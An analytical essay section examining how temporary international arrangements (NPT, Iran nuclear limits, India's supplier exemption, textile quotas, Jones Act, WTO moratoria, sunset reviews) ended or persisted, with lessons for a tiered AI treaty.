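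The review process has done little to make up for this. The conferences of 2000 and 2010 agreed on many disarmament steps, but the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 ended without an agreed outcome. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states quarrelled about one another's arsenals at the 2026 conference but worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed between the first and last drafts, including the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. That principle had been the non-nuclear states' main reassurance since 1995.

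Even the weakened text failed, mainly over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, objecting that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the document forward. He then sought agreement on strengthening the review process alone, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The treaty remains in force, and the next review conference is due in 2031.

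### Iran's expiring limits

Iran had accepted almost the same sentence in 2015, when it reaffirmed in the preamble to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (the Iran nuclear deal) that it would never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. That promise had no end date, but most of the limits that backed it up were set to expire.

Iran concluded its nuclear deal in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran, which had hidden parts of its programme for years, accepted tighter limits than other non-nuclear states in return for relief from sanctions. Japan and Brazil, for example, may enrich uranium under inspection without a special cap. Once Iran had carried out the deal, the other governments would treat its programme like that of any other non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

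| Restriction | Length | Due to end |
|---|---|---|
| UN limits on trade in conventional arms | 5 years | 2020 |
| UN limits on missile activity and trade | 8 years | 2023 |
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years | 2026 |
| Enrichment to 3.67% at most, and a stockpile of 300 kg | 15 years | 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | 20 years | 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | 2041 |

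This schedule depended only slightly on Iran's conduct. The eight-year restrictions could end sooner if international inspectors concluded that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use, but no rule delayed any end date if the inspectors still had doubts. The main response to serious misconduct was to restore all the UN sanctions at once.

American critics attacked the end dates from the start. They worried about breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb. The deal lengthened it from two or three months to about a year, but only for the first decade or so. After 2031 Iran could have enriched as much uranium as it liked, and the sanctions would have been gone. In January 2018 President Trump demanded limits with no expiry date, so that Iran would have no path to a bomb "not just for ten years, but forever".

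The deal's defenders replied that the ban on weapons and the ordinary inspections would continue after the special limits ended. They argued that Iran would not have signed permanent limits, and that a US president who distrusted Iran in 2031 would have all the options available in 2015, along with 15 years of inspectors' knowledge. They could not promise that Iran would be trustworthy by then. The schedule was based on the assumption that time would help, but it included no test of whether it had.

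Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year. In July 2019 it exceeded both the stockpile limit and the 3.67% cap, which had lasted three and a half of its planned 15 years. By April 2021 it was enriching to 60%, close to weapons grade. Critics of the deal had objected that the limits would end in 2031, but leaving it made them end more than a decade sooner, although critics can fairly say that this showed how quickly Iran could abandon them.

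### A deadline that passed for some governments

The Security Council had endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which also set out how UN sanctions could return. If any participant reported "significant non-performance" by another, the sanctions would come back unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, even if most of the Council supported it, and no other member could veto their return.

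The United States tried to use this procedure in 2020, but almost all the other Council members said it had lost the right when it left the deal. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered the procedure on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites and less than two months before the resolution was due to expire. Only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

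The resolution was due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's Adoption Day. On that date Iran, Russia and China declared that it had ended and that the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme was over. The three European governments and the United States said the old sanctions were still in force.

The disagreement is over whether the European notice was valid. Iran and its supporters argued that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves by keeping sanctions they were due to lift in October 2023, and had not properly used its dispute procedure. The Europeans said that Iran's breaches justified both keeping the sanctions and giving notice. Resolution 2231 ends ten years after Adoption Day unless the earlier sanctions have already returned, so if the notice was valid, the resolution did not end on 18 October 2025. The text seems to favour the Europeans, but no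 court is likely to rule on it, and Russia and China do not consider themselves bound by the sanctions. The major powers therefore disagree about whether the sunset took effect, even though its date was exact.

### An exception for India

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2008 it obtained much of what the treaty offers. Exporting countries had founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1992 the group's members agreed to sell reactors and fuel to non-nuclear states only if those states opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. The 1995 conference endorsed that rule as part of the package that made the treaty permanent. India could not meet it without opening its weapons programme to inspection.

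In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to seek an exemption for India as a "responsible state with advanced nuclear technology". India made several promises:

- to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, and place the civilian ones under international inspection;
- to sign an additional agreement giving inspectors wider access at those facilities;
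- to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests;
- to follow the suppliers' export rules, and not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries without it;
- to support negotiations on a ban on producing material for bombs.

India argued its case on merit, citing its conduct rather than the date it had tested. But most of that conduct was not new, since India had already stopped testing after 1998 and had a fairly good record on exports. India also chose which facilities counted as civilian. It listed 14 of its 22 power reactors, some still under construction, for inspection and left the other eight available for military use.

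The US Congress changed the law in 2006, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved an inspection agreement on 1 August 2008. The suppliers' group, which then had 45 members and worked by consensus, had the final say. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that held out for trade to stop automatically if India tested again. After India publicly repeated its commitment to its halt on testing, and under heavy American pressure, they settled for consultations instead. The group granted the exemption on 6 September, with no end date.

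Pakistan called the arrangement discriminatory because it named one country and gave no criteria that another could meet. Pakistan asked for a similar agreement and the United States refused, mainly because the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Those sales were a serious reason to treat the two countries differently, but a published standard on exports could have covered them, and Pakistan would have known what it had to change. Pakistan also warned that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons, which was plausible because India was short of uranium at the time.

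India had made a similar complaint at the WTO, where it challenged the European Union's closed list of favoured countries, which included Pakistan. Four years after winning that case, India was the only country favoured by another closed list.

States inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty had a different grievance. Kimball and Rydell write that many suppliers later ignored the 1995 principle. Countries such as Brazil and South Africa had given up nuclear weapons programmes and accepted full inspection to qualify for nuclear trade. India qualified while keeping its nuclear weapons, helped by its large market and because Washington wanted a partner against China.

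The exemption did not give India the legal status of a nuclear-weapon state or membership in the suppliers' group. India applied to join in May 2016, and Pakistan applied within days. China blocked India's application that June, insisting that the group first agree on a rule for every applicant outside the treaty.

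## Trade exceptions that were meant to be temporary

India's nuclear exemption has no end date, and its sponsors did not present it as temporary. In trade, strong economies have more often asked for exceptions that would last a few years or be reviewed regularly. These exceptions resemble the upper tier of an AI treaty more closely than the delays granted to poor countries do, because the states with the most bargaining power gained from keeping them.

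### Textile quotas: half the work on the last day

From the early 1960s, the United States, several European countries and a few other importers limited how much cloth and clothing they bought from poorer countries. GATT's ordinary rules banned most such quotas. The first agreement to allow them, in 1961, was for one year. Later agreements covered wool and synthetic fibres as well as cotton, and lasted until the end of 1994.

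The Agreement on Textiles and Clothing, one of the WTO's founding agreements, then gave importers ten years to remove the quotas. At each of four stages, an importing country had to bring a share of its textile trade under normal rules, which meant lifting any quotas on those products. The agreement measured the shares by the country's 1990 import volume. The remaining quotas had to grow faster at each stage.

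| Date | Share of 1990 imports to free | Running total | Growth of a quota that used to grow 6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1995 | 16% | 16% | 6.96% |
| 1 January 1998 | 17% | 33% | 8.70% |
| 1 January 2002 | 18% | 51% | 11.05% |
| 1 January 2005 | 49% | 100% | no quota left |

The last column comes from multiplying the old growth rate by 1.16, then 1.25, then 1.27. Over ten years, a quota that started at 6% annual growth would reach about 2.3 times its original size, while one that started at 1% would grow by only about 16%. The formula therefore helped exporters under the tightest limits the least.

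Importers could meet the early percentages almost without lifting a quota. The Daily Star (2005) explains that the agreement's product list covered all textiles and clothing, including goods that had never been under quota. Such goods made up roughly a third of 1990 imports in both the United States and the EU. The first two stages together came to 33%, so these goods could cover nearly all of an importer's commitments for seven years.

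The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* required each stage to include some yarn, fabric, made-up goods and clothing, but let the importing country choose the products. In 1997 the exporting countries' own bureau analysed the plans of the United States, the EU, Canada and Norway for the first two stages. According to the trade bulletin SUNS (1997), it found that most of the chosen products had already been free of restrictions. The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for the US Congress, confirms that importers left the most sensitive products until last.

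All of this was legal. The drafters had set targets for the volume of trade, when what mattered to exporters was the number of quotas that actually held them back. (An AI treaty that promised to release half of all controlled chips by a certain year would invite the same trick, since incumbents could start with chips that nobody needed a licence for.)

By 2003 an exporter had good reason to doubt that the United States and the EU would lift so many quotas in one day. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, pointed out in *Threadbare Excuses* that most of the products due for release were still under quota. It partly blamed American delay for the collapse of that year's WTO conference in Cancún. In March 2004 industry associations from the United States, Turkey and Mexico met in Istanbul and called for the quotas to continue until the end of 2007. According to UNCTAD,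 the WTO's director-general consulted members that August and found no consensus even for a special meeting on the subject.

The agreement expired on 1 January 2005, ending the quotas and every other restriction under it. Its final article stated, "There shall be no extension of this Agreement." Importing countries could not stop the expiry on their own. To keep the quotas, they would have needed the consent of the countries whose exports they were limiting, so India or China could have blocked an extension.

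American and European clothing makers had gained most from the delay, but the quotas also reserved part of the market for smaller exporters by holding back the most competitive ones, above all China. That is probably why Turkish and Mexican firms wanted more time. In the American market, the average price of the Chinese goods freed from quotas in 2005 fell by 43%, which gives some idea of the competition other suppliers had been protected from.

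China's textile exports soon faced limits again. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it accepted a clause that let other members limit these exports until the end of 2008 if a surge disrupted their markets. The United States first used the clause in late 2003, against knit fabric, bras and dressing gowns that had been freed from quotas at an earlier stage, and used it again within months of the last quotas ending. In June 2005 the EU negotiated limits on ten kinds of Chinese textiles until the end of 2007. European retailers had already ordered far more than the limits allowed, and that summer tens of millions of jumpers, trousers and bras piled up in ports until the two sides agreed a second deal. A broader agreement between the United States and China ran from 2006 to the end of 2008.

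Those limits also expired on time. The strong economies had kept a restriction on China for up to four extra years, but only because China had agreed to it in advance as a condition of membership.

### The Jones Act: a review every two years

The American shipping exemption from GATT rules never had an end date. Under section 27 of the Merchant Marine Act of 1920, usually called the Jones Act, only ships built in the United States, with American owners and mostly American crews, may carry goods between American ports. The ban on foreign-built ships would normally break GATT's rules against favouring domestic products.

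The exemption began as a by-product of another temporary arrangement. In 1947 governments expected a larger body, the International Trade Organization, to take over GATT within a few years. They therefore applied GATT "provisionally" and agreed that its main rules would bind them only as far as their existing laws allowed. The US Congress never approved the larger organization. The provisional arrangement lasted 47 years, and old laws such as the Jones Act remained exempt throughout.

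When governments created the WTO, they abolished this general protection for old laws but made one exception. It covers laws that forbid foreign-built ships from operating between points in a country's own waters, provided the laws predate the country's GATT membership. The text does not name the United States, but no other country uses the exception. Congress may keep or loosen the U.S. law but may not make it more restrictive.

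WTO members must review the exemption within five years, and every two years after that, to determine whether the conditions that created the need for it "still prevail". The text does not define those conditions or set any consequence for a finding that they no longer exist. In the reviews, the United States has maintained that nothing relevant has changed. Japan, the EU and others have questioned this, and the members have moved on to the next review.

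The exemption continues unless members agree to end it, and the United States can withhold its agreement. This benefits American shipyards and the shipping companies that already own American-built vessels. Their customers pay for it, since a large cargo ship costs several times as much to build in the United States as in South Korea or China. Defenders of the law say the country needs shipyards and sailors in wartime. That is a serious argument, but it would justify a permanent exemption and gives no reason to call this one reviewable.

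Other members that object to the exemption may retaliate in one way, by placing matching limits on American-built ships. This threat is of little use because the United States sells very few merchant vessels abroad.

### The peace clause and Brazil's cotton case

The WTO's farm agreement let rich countries keep paying large subsidies within agreed limits. Article 13, known as the peace clause, protected many of those subsidies from legal challenge for nine years, until the end of 2003. Other members could still bring a case if a government's support for a particular crop exceeded the level it had decided on in 1992.

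The clause would lapse unless members agreed by consensus to extend it. The United States and the EU, whose subsidies it mostly protected, wanted more time. A draft text at Cancún in September 2003 left the number of extra months blank. Developing countries had no reason to agree to an extension without deep subsidy cuts in return. The conference collapsed, and the clause expired on schedule.

By then Brazil had already challenged American cotton subsidies. It brought its case in September 2002, fifteen months before the clause expired, arguing that the United States had broken the 1992 condition. The panel agreed in 2004. It calculated that American support for cotton was about $2 billion in 1992 and about $4 billion in 2001. The United States lost again on appeal in March 2005.

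The United States repealed one of the subsidies in 2006 but kept most of the rest. In 2009 WTO arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate, and Brazil prepared to raise tariffs and suspend protection for American patents and copyrights. The United States then agreed to pay $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and settled the dispute in 2014 with a final payment of $300 million.

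The end of the clause therefore removed the subsidies' legal protection but not the subsidies themselves. It did not start a wave of litigation either, perhaps because a case as large as Brazil's takes years and costs a great deal to prepare.

India later obtained a safer peace clause, one that stays in force even if negotiations fail. In December 2013 WTO members agreed not to challenge developing countries whose existing programmes of public grain purchases exceeded the subsidy limits, and they planned to negotiate a permanent solution by 2017. India, which buys huge quantities of grain at fixed prices, worried that its protection might lapse if those talks failed. In July 2014 it blocked the Trade Facilitation Agreement, and it lifted the block only after the other members promised to keep the clause until they adopted a permanent solution. They have not adopted one, so India remains protected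 despite the deadlock.

### Customs duties on downloads

In May 1998, WTO ministers declared that members would continue not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. This e-commerce moratorium, as it is usually called, applied equally to every member, so it was not strictly an exception for strong economies. But it mainly benefited countries that export software, films and other digital products, above all the United States. Several developing countries came to see it as a restriction on their right to raise revenue and build their own digital industries.

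WTO members gave up little in 1998 when they promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, since few products then crossed borders digitally, according to Jose (2026) in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*. The promise was temporary from the start, because members had to renew it by consensus, normally at ministerial conferences about two years apart. It lapsed after the conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003, which both failed for other reasons, but members revived it in 2001 and 2004 without much trouble. Nobody could enforce it through WTO dispute settlement. Jose thinks the practical difficulty of taxing a download probably did more to prevent duties than the promise did.

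Members never agreed on a definition of "electronic transmission." Indonesia created a tariff category for some digital goods and argued that the moratorium covered only the signal that carries a film, not the film itself.

Renewing the moratorium became harder as digital trade grew. In 2022 a group that included India, Indonesia and South Africa threatened to block renewal, and members agreed only in the last days of the conference. Their decision was the first to name an end date, 31 March 2024, unless they extended the moratorium again. The next decision, in 2024, was stricter. It said the moratorium would end at the following conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and did not mention another extension.

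At that conference, in Yaoundé, almost every government was willing to extend the moratorium for some period. The United States first asked for a permanent moratorium, then for ten years. Kanth reports that the United States apparently also told African governments it would renew their duty-free access to the American market only if they accepted a permanent moratorium. It finally asked for nearly five years, until the end of 2030. India seemed ready to accept five years. Brazil, with support from Turkey, would agree only to the usual two years.

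*MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations* (Goh, 2026) reports that Brazil objected that a five-year term would break with the practice since 1998, that nobody had defined an electronic transmission, and that a longer promise would restrict developing countries' freedom to set their own digital policies. After hours of talks between the two governments, the conference ran out of time, and the moratorium lapsed at the end of March.

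The moratorium on digital import duties ended because Brazil and the United States both wanted to renew it but could not agree for how long. Either could block the other's preferred term, and the moratorium would expire without an agreement. Governments that wanted the right to tax digital imports therefore gained it without having to block renewal themselves. Brazil and the United States had little to fear from the lapse because no member was charging such duties, which may explain why neither gave way.

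### Complaints about lawful patent policies

A second moratorium expired at Yaoundé, and this one mostly protected weaker states. WTO members normally bring a case when another member has broken a rule. They can also bring a "non-violation complaint", which alleges that a lawful measure has deprived them of a benefit they could reasonably have expected from an agreement. (A rarer type, the "situation complaint", does not need a measure at all.)

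Colombia's usual example is a cap on medicine prices. A country might respect every patent and still face a complaint that its price controls had made the patents worth less than their owners expected. At a General Council meeting in December 2025, Colombia's delegate pointed out that one rich country had used such controls to cut the monthly cost of insulin from $400 to $35 (quoted in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium*, 2026).

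Article 64 of TRIPS excluded non-violation and situation complaints for the first five years, until 1 January 2000. The TRIPS Council was supposed to use that time to work out how such complaints should apply. Ministers could extend the period only by consensus. The council has never agreed on a recommendation. Ministers renewed the exclusion at Doha in 2001, after a gap of almost two years, and members kept extending it until 2026.

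Members disagree about the default rule when no moratorium is in force. The United States and Switzerland hold that the complaints were only suspended, so members can bring them as soon as the moratorium ends. Most other members disagree. The South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) sets out their case, which is that Article 64 requires a consensus decision on the scope of the complaints and how they would work, that members have never made one, and that letting a moratorium lapse does not count as one. On that reading, the expiry ended a political promise not to sue but did not make the complaints admissible.

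The American reading fits the wording of Article 64 a little better, since its second paragraph bars the complaints for only five years. The majority's reading makes more sense of the third paragraph, which would have little purpose if the complaints would apply even without an agreed scope. Gervais, a law professor who has followed the question since the original negotiations, takes a middle position in *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired* (2026). He thinks members may now file such complaints but would find them very hard to win.

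At Yaoundé, several developing countries wanted any extension of the moratorium on duties for downloads to come with an equal extension of the moratorium on patent complaints. The United States wanted the first to be permanent and the second to end. It could end the second by withholding its consent, and Kanth reports that Britain and Switzerland apparently supported it. Colombia then asked for an extension of just three to six months. According to Goh, many members agreed, but two were not ready to, which was enough to block the proposal.

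Patent owners gain from the lapse, at least in theory. No WTO panel has fully heard a complaint of this kind under TRIPS, and a challenge to price controls would probably fail, because so many countries use them that a patent owner could hardly be surprised. According to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, the United States has filed no WTO complaint of any kind since 2019. Gervais expects the lapse to affect bilateral trade talks instead, where a government could use the threat of a complaint as leverage.

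### No revival in Geneva

Ministers referred both moratoria to the General Council in Geneva. In May 2026 Turkey said it would no longer block a temporary extension of the e-commerce moratorium. That left Brazil the only country holding out for two years, according to Kanth (2026), in *WTO*. But the council's meeting of 5 and 6 October ended without decisions, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* describes the e-commerce moratorium as still lapsed.

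Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) found no real progress on any major subject that autumn and attributed this to governments' preoccupation with wars, energy prices and tariffs. The patent moratorium made no progress either. The TRIPS Council met again on 12 and 13 November, but the summary that opens the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026) does not mention the moratorium.

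The United States has built a substitute for the moratorium it lost. Since 8 May, a group of WTO members has promised not to charge each other duties on electronic transmissions, expressly including their content. The group had 23 members in May and 25, including the EU, by September. Separately, 67 WTO members plan to apply an e-commerce agreement with a similar promise on an interim basis. The United States has not joined that agreement.

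Kanth quotes unnamed trade envoys who call the American initiative a flagrant violation of WTO rules, because adding an agreement among only some members to the WTO's treaties requires consensus. That objection seems stronger against the separate agreement, whose parties do want it added to those treaties. A group of countries hardly needs permission to continue not charging a tax. The American group's promise gives Washington the open-ended commitment it wanted from some of its main trading partners, though Brazil, India and China have not joined.

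## Why some temporary arrangements ended and others did not

The WTO's moratorium on digital duties lapsed even though almost every government was willing to extend it, while the Jones Act exemption has survived every review despite continued questions from other members. Governments' wish to end an arrangement therefore does not reliably predict whether it will end. The table compares twenty arrangements that had an end date, an exit criterion, a scheduled review or at least an expectation that countries would outgrow them.

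| Arrangement | Promised end | If governments agreed on nothing | Who judged | Who gained from delay | What was paid | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay on CFCs | 2010 | ended | fixed date | CFC users in developing countries | grants from the Multilateral Fund | ended on time |
| Climate convention's country lists | review by 1998 | continued | all parties, with the country's consent | countries outside Annex I | aid of no set amount | lists remain, but no longer decide emissions targets |
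| Kyoto emissions targets | 2012 | ended | fixed date | countries without targets | nothing | some states took targets to 2020; none since |
| Developing-country status in the WTO | when countries outgrew it | continued | each country | self-declared developing countries | American support for Brazil's OECD bid | status remains; four countries gave up new claims |
| Delays on customs reform | dates each country chose | ended | each country | slower reformers | aid agreed case by case | 89% of commitments in force by June 2026 |
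| Export-subsidy exemption | $1,000 a head for three years | ended | WTO secretariat's figures | poorer exporting countries | nothing | 12 of 21 countries crossed the line by 2017; India kept its subsidies |
| Delay on drug patents | 2005 | ended | fixed date | Indian generic firms | end of textile quotas | ended on time |
| LDCs' exemption from patent rules | 2006 | ended, but members had to extend it on request | TRIPS Council | LDCs | a vague promise of technology | three extensions, now to 2034 |
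| LDC list | two of three development tests | continued until the UN set a date | experts, then the General Assembly | exporters in LDCs | some trade access after leaving | nine departures in 55 years |
| World Bank's cheapest loans | income line | continued until the Bank acted | World Bank | borrowers | gradual withdrawal | some countries left; several came back |
| Washington naval ratios | end of 1936 at the earliest | continued until one power gave notice | any one power | United States and Britain | limits on Pacific bases | ended in 1936 after Japan's notice |
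| Non-Proliferation Treaty | decision after 25 years | continued, on the likelier reading | majority of the parties | five nuclear-weapon states | promises of disarmament | permanent since 1995 |
| Iran's nuclear limits | 2026 to 2041 | ended | fixed dates | governments that feared an Iranian bomb | relief from sanctions | collapsed from 2018 |
| Textile quotas | 2005 | ended | fixed date | American and European clothing makers | drug patents, in the same bargain | ended on time |
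| Extra textile limits on China | 2008 | ended | importing country | American and European clothing makers | WTO membership | ended on time |
| Jones Act exemption | review every two years | continued | all members, by consensus | American shipyards | nothing | still in force |
| Peace clause for farm subsidies | end of 2003 | ended | fixed date | American and European farmers | nothing | ended on time; most cotton subsidies stayed |
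| India's protection for grain purchases | permanent solution by 2017 | continued | all members, by consensus | India | nothing | still in force |
| Moratorium on digital duties | next ministerial conference | ended | all members, by consensus | exporters of digital products | nothing | mostly renewed; lapsed in 2026 |
| Moratorium on certain patent complaints | 2000 | ended, with disputed effect | all members, by consensus | countries that cap drug prices | nothing | mostly renewed; lapsed in 2026 |

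### When inaction ends an arrangement

Twelve of the twenty arrangements would end unless governments agreed otherwise. Five of these ended for everyone on the original date. The customs delays and the subsidy exemption have ended for most of the measures or countries they covered, and the Kyoto targets and the two moratoria lapsed after being renewed. Iran's limits collapsed before they were due to end, and the LDCs' patent exemption is still running.

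Of the other eight arrangements, which would continue by default, only the Washington treaty has ended for everyone. Individual countries have graduated from the LDC list and the World Bank's arrangement, but the remaining five arrangements are still in force.

The default rule matters most when the side that loses from delay can also block a renewal, as it could in all five arrangements that ended on time. The patent rules offer the closest thing to a fair comparison, because the same treaty gave two groups of countries a delay that would lapse by default, but only the LDCs had a right to an extension. The LDCs' delay is still in force, while India's has ended. Rich countries also had more money at stake in India, so the right to an extension may not explain the whole difference.

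Some cases fit this pattern badly. Developing countries could have blocked the digital moratorium at any conference, yet they renewed it for most of 28 years. Bangladesh would have left the LDC list automatically in November 2026, but no country cared enough to oppose a deferral. Japan's case fits only loosely, since inaction would have prolonged the naval ratios, but Japan could end them without anyone's consent.

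A more serious objection is that governments negotiate the default rule too. The United States secured continuation as the default for its shipping law, and India did the same for its grain purchases. Perhaps the default merely reflects who was stronger when the parties signed. If so, writing a better default into a treaty would not help countries too weak to insist on it.

The peace clause is some evidence against that view. In 2003 the United States and the EU were still the strongest members of the WTO and wanted to keep the clause, but they could not get an extension. A default rule can therefore bind a strong party that later regrets it. It is hard to conclude more from twenty cases that were not picked at random. A different selection would change the counts, and there is no control group to show what would have happened to the textile agreement without its ban on extensions.

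### When the favoured party no longer needs it

Perhaps temporary arrangements end when the favoured party has little left to lose. Laos left the LDC list on schedule, and it sells little to the countries that give LDCs special access. South Korea and Singapore gave up future claims to special treatment in the WTO after they became rich. Developing countries stopped using CFCs when they could buy substitutes.

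The explanation that countries give up privileges they no longer need easily becomes circular. If the only evidence that a country no longer needed a privilege is that it gave the privilege up, no case could count against the explanation. A fairer test is whether the favoured party still wanted the privilege shortly before the deadline. In 2004, American clothing makers were asking for three more years of quotas, but the quotas ended anyway. The peace clause also ended against the wishes of the governments it protected.

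An arrangement can also outlast the need for it. Qatar still has developing-country status in the WTO and under the Montreal Protocol because it loses nothing by keeping it. Need seems to matter mainly where leaving is voluntary or easy to postpone. Where an arrangement ends by default and others can block its renewal, the favoured party may lose it while still wanting it.

### When somebody pays

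The CFC delay ended on time with grants from the Multilateral Fund, and it is the best evidence that paying countries to adjust helps end temporary arrangements. Aid has also helped with customs reform. The LDCs, by contrast, were promised technology in terms that nobody could measure, and their patent deadline has been extended three times.

The peace clause ended without compensation, and the textile quotas ended as part of a trade-off, without a fund. Concessions and grants can also help establish or prolong an arrangement. The nuclear-weapon states promised disarmament to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, and limits on Pacific bases helped persuade Japan to accept a smaller navy. Under the Montreal Protocol, access to grants gives countries a reason to stay in the lower tier after the original delay ends.

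Paying the favoured party to give up its advantage can end a tier, whereas paying the restricted party makes the tier easier to live with. In an AI regime, the favoured states would probably be among the richest in the world, so it is hard to see who could afford to buy them out.

### What a random sample of treaties adds

In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studies treaty design in general, using 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's public register. The agreements date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of coders identified the problems each agreement addressed, and a separate group recorded its design, so that coders' views of the problems could not influence how they read the clauses.

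End dates are common. In Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law*, over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones have a fixed term. Her chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016) finds that 19% of all the agreements have an escape clause, which lets a state set aside a duty in certain circumstances without leaving the agreement, and 70% have a withdrawal clause. Only 13 agreements, around 6%, have no fixed term, escape clause or withdrawal clause.

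*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) finds that governments use fixed terms more often when they are unsure how the gains from a deal will change and when they are more averse to risk, and less often when such terms are burdensome. The working paper *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing laws and institutions also matter.

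The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 is her best example for the question of tiers. It gave each exporting country a quota, which also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers were growing fast and wanted flexibility. A fixed term let both sides sign. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share of the total fell from 39.2% to 30.8%, a decline of only about a fifth in two decades. The United States had joined to keep Latin American economies stable during the Cold War, and the quotas ended once it no longer had that reason to support them.

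Fixed terms may also make agreements easier to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) reports that agreements without fixed terms took twice as long to negotiate. Subject matter could explain part of that gap, if governments tend to want permanent rules on the hardest subjects.

None of this establishes how often cooperation stops when a term ends. Koremenos notes that governments often follow one fixed-term agreement with another, and her sampling rules count an extended agreement only once. The sample also contains few agreements that set substantially different terms for different parties. In an early version, described in Koremenos's 2009 working paper, 79% of the 142 agreements were symmetric, 19% were mildly asymmetric (mostly in procedural rights such as voting) and 2% were profoundly asymmetric.

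A fixed term can also hide a default of continuation. Pohl (2013), in *Temporal Validity of International Investment Agreements*, examined 2,061 treaties that protect foreign investors:

| What happens after the initial term | Share of treaties |
|---|---|
| Continues indefinitely unless a party ends it | 60% |
| Renews itself for further fixed terms | 32% |
| No initial term; open-ended from the start | about 4.5% |
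| Renews itself once and then expires | slightly over 1% |

Almost all investment treaties have an initial term, but hardly any expire automatically when it ends. UNCTAD's *International Investment Policymaking in Transition* (2013) estimated that, by the end of that year, either party would be able to end more than 1,300 of them at any time. It named four countries as examples of those that had done so, which together had given notice on twelve treaties. India has since moved to end or renegotiate more than fifty of its own. Most treaties also continue to protect existing investments for 10 or 15 years after termination.

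### How often governments renew

The best figures on renewal come from import duties. A country may put anti-dumping duties on goods that foreign firms sell too cheaply, and countervailing duties on goods that foreign governments subsidise. American law ends these duties after five years unless the Commerce Department finds that the dumping or subsidy would probably continue or return, and the US International Trade Commission (USITC) finds the same about the harm to American industry (USITC, *Sunset Reviews*).

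The agencies began 685 reviews between July 1998 and September 2008, according to USITC's *Five-Year (“Sunset”) Review Status* (2008). In 126 of them no American producer responded, and the duty ended. The Commission reached a decision in 530 others. Adding up its figures gives

385 duties kept + 145 duties revoked = 530 decisions,

so it kept the duty 73% of the time. An expiry date was very good at clearing away protection that nobody would defend, and much weaker where an industry asked to keep it. That fits both the default rule and the idea that privileges end when their holders stop needing them.

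The WTO has required sunset reviews of anti-dumping measures since 1995. *Anti-Dumping Sunset Reviews*, by de Melo, Cadot and Tumurchudur, compares measures around the world from 1979 to 2005. It estimates that the tendency to revoke a measure at five years rose from between 0 and 2% to 45% after the rule took effect. But much of the change came from small and new users of these duties, and less from the large traditional users. Some countries also seem to have complied by choice rather than because the rule forced them to.

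One likely reason some temporary duties did not end is that the importing country itself decides whether to extend them. Bown and Wauters, in *United States*, examine a 2005 ruling on American duties on Mexican steel pipes for oil wells. The WTO's Appellate Body held that a review of whether to extend a duty need not analyze causation, which presumably makes extension easier.

Domestic sunset clauses have a similar record. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, explains that they make a power easier to end in the United States. Repealing a permanent power that the president wants to keep usually takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress, because the president can veto the repeal, while a simple majority can let a temporary power expire. Yet in December 2023 Congress extended a foreign surveillance power known as Section 702, despite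 evidence that FBI staff had misused it, and in April 2024 Congress renewed it hours after it had expired. Lauenroth still values the sunset because it forced the government to defend the power in public.

American states also review agencies and laws on a schedule. The Mercatus Center found that in several states most of the agencies and laws reviewed survived, many with changes. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* (Jones and Quandt, 2025) concludes that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is a deliberate choice.

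### When the favoured side is also the stronger military power

An AI tier would probably favour states that are also strong militarily. Only three of the twenty arrangements concern military power, and the stronger side did not accept the limit it had imposed on the weaker side in any of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent. The naval ratios ended, but Japan won equality only by ending the limits on every fleet. Iran's limits collapsed before most of them were due to end.

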